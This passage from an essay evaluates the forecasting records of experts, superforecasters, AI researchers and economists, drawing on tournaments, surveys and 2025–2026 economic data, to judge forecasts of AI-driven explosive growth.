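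Tetlock's study probably made experts look worse than they are. Bryan Caplan, an economist, objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions the experts would have found too easy, so the results cover only matters on which experts disagree. The three fixed options also helped the random guesser by ruling out absurd predictions. The experts answered anonymously and had little reason to work hard. The top option in the GDP example covers both 3.5 percent and 30 percent growth, so a question like this could not have shown who was right about explosive growth.

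The economist John Cochrane made a different objection in a reply to Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). He agreed that economists are poor at predicting what will happen next, but said their main work is conditional forecasting, such as estimating the effect of a proposed tax. He thought hedgehogs were better at this. His example was Milton Friedman, who in 1968 correctly argued from a simple theory that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down.

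Cochrane chose his example after the fact, and nobody has scored economists' conditional forecasts the way Tetlock scored unconditional ones. But Cochrane is right that Tetlock's results don't show how well economists make conditional forecasts, and much of the growth dispute depends on such forecasts.

### Superforecasters

Tetlock's 2005 study measured how well experts forecast under ordinary conditions. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament to find out how good forecasts could get. Five research teams recruited forecasters and competed for the lowest Brier scores on hundreds of questions about world events.

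The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its best methods put the probability on the correct side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. They beat the other teams by 40 percent, and beat the simple average of forecasts from a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60 percent. Tetlock and Mellers credited recruitment, training in probability, and working in teams or markets with an improvement of roughly 10 percent each. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35 percent.

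Each year the project also moved its most accurate 2 percent of forecasters into special teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average the next year, as we would expect if they had just been lucky. This is good evidence that some people have a lasting skill at forecasting.

Whether they are better than experts is another matter. Supporters often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30 percent. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the consultancy Arb, examined this claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The figure began as a leak to *The Washington Post*, and an unpublished study by Goldstein and colleagues later reported a difference of about 35 percent. Leech and Yagudin found several problems with using it to compare people:

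- The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. It had few trades. The Good Judgment Project instead weighted its forecasters by past accuracy and other traits, then pushed the combined probability away from 50 percent.
- When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. The simple average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.
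- Goldstein and colleagues picked the project's best method after seeing the results, though several others came within 2 percent of it.
- The winning method combined superforecasters with a much larger number of regular forecasters. Nobody tested superforecasters alone.

A later IFP article by Leech and Yagudin, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), puts the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10 percent, which was not statistically significant. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they were forecasting, since a specialist on East Africa could have been trading on the price of the rouble.

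A project with 217 questions about infectious diseases gives a better comparison. Experienced forecasters did 3 percent better than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so they were probably better forecasters than their colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute found experts and experienced forecasters equally accurate on the short-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

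Inside information can still matter a great deal. In early December 2021, US intelligence agencies were warning of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, but users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put the chance above 50 percent until mid-February 2022.

### Social scientists and epidemiologists

Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, tested how well social scientists predict the social trends they study. They ran two tournaments, with 86 teams in the first and 120 in the second. The teams received past data and made monthly forecasts for up to a year of trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias.

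On average, the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Combining forecasts usually cancels some of their errors, which may have helped the public. The scientists also did no better than simple statistical models, such as one that predicts the historical average. The more accurate scientists tended to have expertise in the trend they were predicting, to work across disciplines and to use simple models based on past data. Subject knowledge therefore helped here, unlike in Tetlock's study.

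Experts did much better in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to make four forecasts for the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The table shows the median answers, with a separate column for the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test.

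| | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | about 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 30 | 50 | about 4.6 |

The experts came closest on every question, but they were far too confident. Experts and laypeople each gave four ranges, one per question, that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true answer, so an average of three per person should have contained it. The actual average was 1.8 for the experts, 0.7 for the numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople.

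Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and more of them were statisticians than epidemiologists. Some may have known the early estimates of the fatality rate, which would explain their large lead on the last two questions. But knowing where to find good data is part of expertise, and it could help economists and AI researchers in the same way.

Infectious disease modellers also underestimated how fast COVID-19 would spread. In mid-March 2020, 18 American modellers gave a combined 80 percent range of 10,500 to 81,500 for reported US cases on 29 March, but the count reached 139,061. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, experts mostly predicted more deaths than occurred. The common error was giving too narrow a range, so the COVID-19 forecasts may not mean that experts tend to underestimate processes that feed on themselves, as explosive growth would.

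### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Almost all of these forecasts covered five years or less. But in two small surveys, in 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked about events up to 25 years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline had passed in 2022.

Specialists were more accurate than other well-informed forecasters at predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. They also beat a rule that predicted no change, by a wide margin for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead. When predicting which countries' borders would change, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Errors grew 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked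 further ahead.

The nuclear result shows that expertise can help over decades, but the sample was tiny. It included 15 specialists across both years, and only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The questions also suited long-range forecasting because bombs take years to build and weapons programmes leave visible signs. Forecasting AI's abilities may be similar, since data centres and chip factories also take years to build. But whether the economy then grows by 3 or 30 percent depends on much more than visible preparations.

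### When experience improves judgement

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions in seconds, tried to settle when people should trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the same signs keep pointing to the same outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

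Weather forecasters meet both conditions, and Tetlock and Gardner count them among the best-calibrated professionals studied. A forecaster who makes one forecast a day for twenty years sees how more than 7,000 of them turned out.

Good intuitions depend on regular patterns and frequent feedback, and people forecasting growth decades ahead can count on neither. Growth in rich countries has been very regular, so economists have good intuitions about ordinary years, but the disagreement is about whether growth would stay that regular if machines could do nearly all work. Feedback is also scarce, since anyone who forecasts growth for 2045–49 will get one result, around 2050. AI researchers learn within months how a new model performs, and economists learn within a year or so whether they were right about a recession. This feedback can give both groups good intuitions, but only about parts of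 the question.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. A growth model calculates its answer without intuition, but the people who build it often use judgement to choose the inputs. Jones and Tonetti used it to set how fast people's own productivity improves, and Erdil and Besiroglu used it to decide how likely each of their nine objections was. Nobody in any field has had the chance to improve their intuitions about full automation through practice.

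### What carries over to explosive growth

Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to forecasts of economic growth. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which professionals gave ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the true answer, mostly on real problems in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90 percent of the ranges did. A growth economist's 90 percent range of 1 to 4 percent a year should therefore probably be wider, and so should the ranges of people who expect explosive growth. The practice questions that Rennert and colleagues gave their panel may have reduced the problem but are unlikely to have removed it.

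The success of simple trend rules carries over less well, because it is much better evidence about the next few years than about the 2040s. Most things change little in a year or two, so a rule that predicts more of the same will win most short forecasting contests, including many that end just before a major change. In almost any decade before 1760, such a rule would have forecast world growth very well but missed the Industrial Revolution.

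Superforecasters' records are also a poor guide to how well they judge very unlikely events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the IARPA questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would be between 10 and 90 percent. Skill in telling a 30 percent chance from a 60 percent chance may not help much in telling a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent chance.

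Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives explosive growth by 2050 a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, both excellent. Someone who initially thought each forecaster equally likely to have the better probability should then give the more sceptical one only a 52 percent chance of having it. If explosive growth does happen, the other forecaster's chance rises to 91 percent. One rare event can therefore reverse a ranking that years of ordinary results seemed to support. When Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues rescored the long-range forecasts in their study as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the specialists' lead disappeared.

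Forecasting practice and subject knowledge seem to work best together, as they did on the disease questions. Leech and Yagudin suspect that subject knowledge matters more in complicated technical fields such as machine learning, but they are only 40 percent confident. An economist or AI researcher with a good forecasting record is therefore likely to forecast better than someone with only the knowledge or only the record, though nobody has yet tested such people on events this rare and distant.

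Forecasters can also check long-range probabilities for consistency without any track record at all. If an event has the same independent chance of happening each year, then

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^n

People often underestimate how quickly small risks add up. If explosive growth had a 1 percent chance of starting in each year from 2026 to 2100, the chance of it starting by 2100 would be about 53 percent. A forecaster who gives it 10 percent over the same period is assuming a yearly chance of only about 0.14 percent. The real chance would vary from year to year as AI improved, but a forecaster can still check whether the yearly figures and the total agree.

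## How well AI researchers and economists have forecast their own subjects

Economists and AI researchers have made forecasts about their own subjects for decades, and many can now be checked. The forecasts cover AI's capabilities, its adoption (how much people use it and pay for it), and growth in total output. Being right about one of these doesn't make a forecaster right about the others. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton had good reason to expect AI to get much better at reading scans, but he was wrong about what would happen to radiologists.

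### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) also lists his 1958 forecast with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took 39 years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

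To judge how often AI researchers were right, we need to look at more than their failures. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, covered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to older predictions that had already failed.

These forecasts were all about capabilities, and they all predicted them too early. That is a good reason to distrust a confident date for machines that can do everything, which most models of explosive growth take as their starting point. But the forecasts are a poor guide to how well AI researchers answer nearer and narrower questions, where progress has lately come sooner than they predicted.

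### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In the first survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The blogger Scott Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023 and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. Their median date for a good high school history essay was 2023, the year he judged that AI had managed it.

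The 2022 survey used the same questions, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none arrived later. Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

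Alexander suspects that many respondents were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem. If so, they would give about the same number whenever anyone asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone date slipped by three years. It would have slipped by six if respondents had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. The good results from 2016 may therefore have been partly luck.

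The dates also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated the same for every occupation.

| | Even chance, 2022 survey | Even chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
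| Machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close together, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Even for tasks alone, the answer depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who had to name a year put a 50% chance at 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that choosing how to combine such answers into one curve also takes judgement.

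Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. They suggest, among other things, that people who think about occupations imagine employers actually replacing workers, despite the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If so, many AI researchers share the economists' view that firms take a long time to use what engineers have built. Either way, the surveys don't give a reliable date for the kind of AI that growth models assume.

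The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named such a result as the moment to panic.

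AI researchers have also overestimated progress in some areas. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, progress after the 2016 survey was faster than expected in language and programming but slower in robotics and game-playing. The median respondent in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could by 2023. A forecaster correcting for these errors should therefore predict earlier dates for automating office work and research, but has much less reason to do so for physical work such as plumbing or nursing. Most models of explosive growth require machines to do that physical work too.

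### Forecasting contests

Surveys give people little reason to try hard, but contests reward accuracy. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI's scores on two difficult tests a year ahead. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, they expected a score of 57 percent and the best model got 68. On MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, they expected about 13 percent and the best model got 50. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH. A year later he made new forecasts for both tests, and the results fell near the middle of his ranges.

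The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between specialists and superforecasters. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and 38 of the questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had put on four AI results that came true, including one on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages.

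| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. We can convert the table into odds with the method Goldman used for agreeing experts. The domain experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so someone who began at even odds on which group understood AI progress better should move to 2.3 to 1 in favour of the experts. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results were independent, and they were far from independent because rapid progress in language models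 produced all of them. Together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result, which means odds of perhaps 4 to 1.

The experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it. On the tournament's climate questions, that optimism made their forecasts less accurate. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the domain experts' was 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

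In both groups, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the trend rule.

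Experts still tend to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 the experts on LEAP, the monthly panel that also forecast growth, predicted the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their median forecast was 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing. The set contained only 15 problems, so that score represents five correct answers and exaggerates the jump, but the 2030 forecast was still much too low.

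### Company leaders and other optimists

In October 2026, Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasting, reviewed 18 months of predictions by different groups. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

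A well-known forecast by Dario Amodei fits the rule. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. After that deadline, estimates for large companies were around 25 to 30 percent, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei's forecast thus came true at his own firm about 18 months after he made it, but most software companies are further behind.

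Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded a forecast they had helped write, *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. At that pace, something the scenario puts a year away takes 16 months. This accuracy is impressive for a forecast most people considered extreme.

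However, Todd's ranking covers only one period of rapid progress. He writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It did, so everyone inclined to expect rapid progress did well, whatever their reasons. A forecaster with the same inclination would have ranked near the bottom over the decades after 1965. Company leaders also have private knowledge of models in development, which helps them forecast the next year but probably helps much less with the 2040s.

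### Revenue, jobs and other signs of adoption

The optimists' record is more mixed on forecasts that depend on what people do with AI. Epoch AI scored 421 people who had predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. These are their median forecasts for six questions, the first four of which test AI capability.

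| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

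The forecasters did well on the capability tests but predicted only about half the actual revenue. Some of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents assumed would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. A year later, superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It projected $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a yearly rate of about $65 billion.

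Measured by spending, buyers have adopted AI faster than even most enthusiasts predicted. But $30 billion is about 0.1 percent of US GDP, and $100 billion is about 0.3 percent. A forecaster could be wrong about 2025 AI revenue by a factor of two and still predict GDP growth to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Older forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that had paid for forecasts on the site Metaculus, scored 69 of them. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the research literature. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though this could be chance. Most of those questions closed before ChatGPT had much effect on the market.

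Predictions about jobs have the worst record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent claims, counted five settled forecasts by September 2026, one correct and four wrong. The correct one was that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. The wrong ones include Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five forecasts are too few for a success rate, and the tracker selects the most prominent ones, but the pattern fits the other evidence.

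Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's advances in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Schmidt also said in 2025 that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within one year. That year has passed and it hasn't happened. Replacing a profession requires people to reorganise companies, change contracts and decide who is responsible for mistakes, none of which is needed for AI to solve a mathematical problem. Economists have studied these changes for longer than AI researchers have.

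### Recessions and booms

Economists have also made large forecasting errors. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts of GDP growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. There were 153 recessions, and BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that the consensus of private-sector economists had predicted only five of them by April of the year before. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year in which they occurred.

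*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* reports that forecasters usually expected recession years to be worse than others, but underestimated how much worse until the year was almost over. They revised their forecasts too slowly as bad news came in, and they also missed strong booms. Private and official forecasts were virtually identical, so agreement between banks, the IMF and finance ministries is not much stronger evidence than any one of their forecasts.

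Recessions came in about one year out of nine in these countries, so someone who never predicted one would have been right nearly 90 percent of the time. Economists' ordinary forecasts, like rules that extend the trend, look good because most years stay close to trend. Explosive growth would be a much larger departure from trend than any recession, and economists have a poor record of predicting such departures.

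The comparison with recessions has limits. Recessions often follow financial panics or sudden falls in spending that can arrive within months. An acceleration caused by AI would first need data centres, power stations and probably robots, and economists could watch companies build them. A study of recessions shows that economists react slowly to unusual news, but not how well they understand a technology's long-run effects.

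### Changes in the productivity trend

Productivity forecasts are a closer test. By Aghion and Bunel's figures for US labour productivity, extending the existing trend in 1995 would have underestimated annual growth by 0.8 percentage points over the next 12 years, and doing the same in 2007 would have overestimated it by 1.2 points over the next ten.

In a review of its own forecasts, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, lists changes in the productivity trend among the main causes of its largest errors. Its output forecasts were too low in the late 1990s, when computers and the internet raised productivity growth, and too high after growth slowed in the mid-2000s. The White House and private forecasters made much the same mistakes.

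So economists predicted neither the start nor the end of the last surge from a new technology. An error of about one point is as large as most of the disagreement among economists about AI. Nothing in their record suggests that they can tell ten years in advance whether Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year or Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 will be closer.

These errors were tiny, though, compared with the possible errors in the dispute over explosive growth. If economists forecast 3 percent growth and it turned out to be 30 percent, their error would be more than twenty times as large as it was in 2007. They have never made an error close to that size about a rich country's trend, but much of that success comes from the steadiness of growth itself.

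### Forecasts for the rest of the century

Economists admit to much more uncertainty when they forecast growth over many decades. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combined a survey of experts with a statistical analysis of past growth. Its median forecast was that world income per person would grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100. The standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, well above what earlier projections had implied. People in 2100 would be about two and a half times as rich as in 2010 if growth were one standard deviation below the median, and 17 times as rich if it were one standard deviation above.

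Even this range implies that explosive growth is unlikely. Ten years of 30 percent growth and eighty of 2 percent would average 4.8 percent a year, about two and a half standard deviations above the median. If the distribution is normal, the chance of an average that high is below 1 percent.

Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson projected long-run growth using a statistical model of past growth in more than a hundred countries, rather than a survey. Rennert and colleagues, who took their own statistical projections from this model, describe the tails of its distribution 100 to 300 years ahead as "quite wide". The tails are wide because growth has varied so much between countries and periods. The model includes no information about AI, so it can't be used to judge whether a new technology would push growth into the upper tail.

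We won't know until about 2100 whether the ranges in these forecasts were wide enough, though the statistical methods are careful and the experts are distinguished. Economists' record in the 1990s and 2000s is a reason for some caution, because they misjudged changes in the trend only a few years ahead.

### Growth with very capable AI

Neither field has a tested record of forecasting how fast an economy grows when AI can do nearly all work, because no economy has yet had such AI. Forecasts of growth under rapid AI progress may not build one either, because they can be scored only if that progress happens. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14 percent. If they are right, there is an 86 percent chance that their growth forecasts for that scenario can never be scored.

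Better forecasting methods haven't removed this obstacle. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. His list of remaining challenges begins with whether they can make conditional forecasts.

People who were accurate about the next few years have so far not agreed about the long run. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely participants thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later. Neither comparison concerned growth, but both are reasons not to treat a good year of benchmark forecasts as a qualification for forecasting the 2040s.

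Forecasts of GDP so far have been too easy to show whether economists or AI researchers forecast better, because anyone who assumed that nothing would change was right. Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most people, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as did most other forecasters.

The tournament's harder questions can be scored in 2030. Participants forecast what share of US GDP would come from software and information services by then, and how many people in rich countries would be in the labour force. Scores on these questions will show whether the people who were less surprised by AI's abilities were also better at predicting the economic effects of those abilities. On a question about AI itself, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts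 gave 9 percent.

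## What the economy shows so far

Official statistics already cover almost four years since ChatGPT's release. In the latest of those years, AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, while US output grew only about 2.3 percent.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) worked out what the statistics should show if explosive growth were coming. According to the summary in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, his model holds labour constant and makes capital 10 percent more productive each year. It sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software, at 1.25.

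Since the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, capital gradually replaces labour. Each time effective capital (the quantity of machines multiplied by their quality) doubles, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by about 15 percent. If capital's share of income were 40 percent, for example, it would rise to about 43 percent. Growth accelerates as capital's share rises, even though the machines never improve any faster.

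Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. The last column updates them with the nearest figures for late 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Slowing | 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% |
| Capital's share of income rises | Rising slowly | Labour's share at its lowest since 1947 |
| Capital goods quickly get cheaper | Slow fall, except for computers | Computer prices rising at a 13.1% annual rate |
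| Capital grows faster than output | Slower than output | AI equipment booming, other construction falling |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Rising slowly | Investment in information processing equipment rising at a 37.4% annual rate |
| Wages grow faster | Slowing | Real hourly pay up 0.7% in a year |

Four of the six signs Nordhaus examined were evidence against an approaching singularity. Capital's share and information capital's share were rising, but so slowly that either would have needed about a century to become dominant. One commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity*, accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity, and would have put the chance of one by 2100 at under 50 percent based on economic arguments of this kind alone.

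The economy no longer clearly fails the productivity test. The figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which also reports average productivity growth of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. Growth has recovered from a poor decade but is not much above that long-run average, and the recovery period includes three years before ChatGPT's release.

Labour's share, at 52.7 percent, fits Nordhaus's prediction better. It also fits Jones's weak-link simulations, in which capital's share starts at 38.2 percent and climbs as machines take over tasks, so we can't use it to determine which model is right.

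Prices have moved in the opposite direction from the one the price test looks for. Computer prices jumped in the third quarter, which Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes to demand for chips. By contrast, Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, write in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that each generation of equipment is much cheaper and more powerful than the last. That may well be true over several years, but in the third quarter demand rose faster than supply. Erdil and Besiroglu did not allow for this possibility when they estimated the cost of an AI worker.

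Weak wage growth is poor evidence against explosive growth. In Nordhaus's model, wages rise because workers become more valuable as they get more machines to work with. But if machines can replace workers completely, as in Trammell and Korinek's formula, extra machines don't raise wages even when output grows explosively.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). But one strong quarter means little, and growth over the last four quarters was about 2.3 percent. The annual rate was 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*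 (2026). It was 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2 percent in the second. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) reported an estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter in late November.

The agency had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. The later revision of 0.9 points is larger than the annual effect that Acemoglu, the OECD, and Aghion and Bunel (in their central estimate) predict from AI, so a single quarter's growth figure cannot confirm or refute their predictions.

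Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but 2.4 percent over the full year. Output was 2.6 percent higher than a year earlier and hours worked were only 0.2 percent higher, so nearly all the growth in output came from workers producing more per hour.

One official series looks unusual. Productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds this series from companies' costs and incomes, and profits per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the same period. If productivity growth of 5 percent lasts for several years and spreads beyond these firms, it will be hard to reconcile with the lowest forecasts.

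### How much of the growth is spending on data centres

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later does useful work with its chips, so growth from construction is different from growth from using AI.

Much of the equipment also comes from abroad. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, the purchase adds nothing to GDP, because statisticians count the $30,000 as investment and then subtract it as an import.

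This explains why estimates for 2025 differed so widely. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information equipment and software. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth that year. Furman's figure counts the purchases, while Goldman's also allows for imports.

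AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026 after accounting for imports, according to Federal Reserve estimates in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points, and without them the contribution would have been about 1.2 points. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of AI-related equipment roughly offset investment in computers and software in the third quarter.

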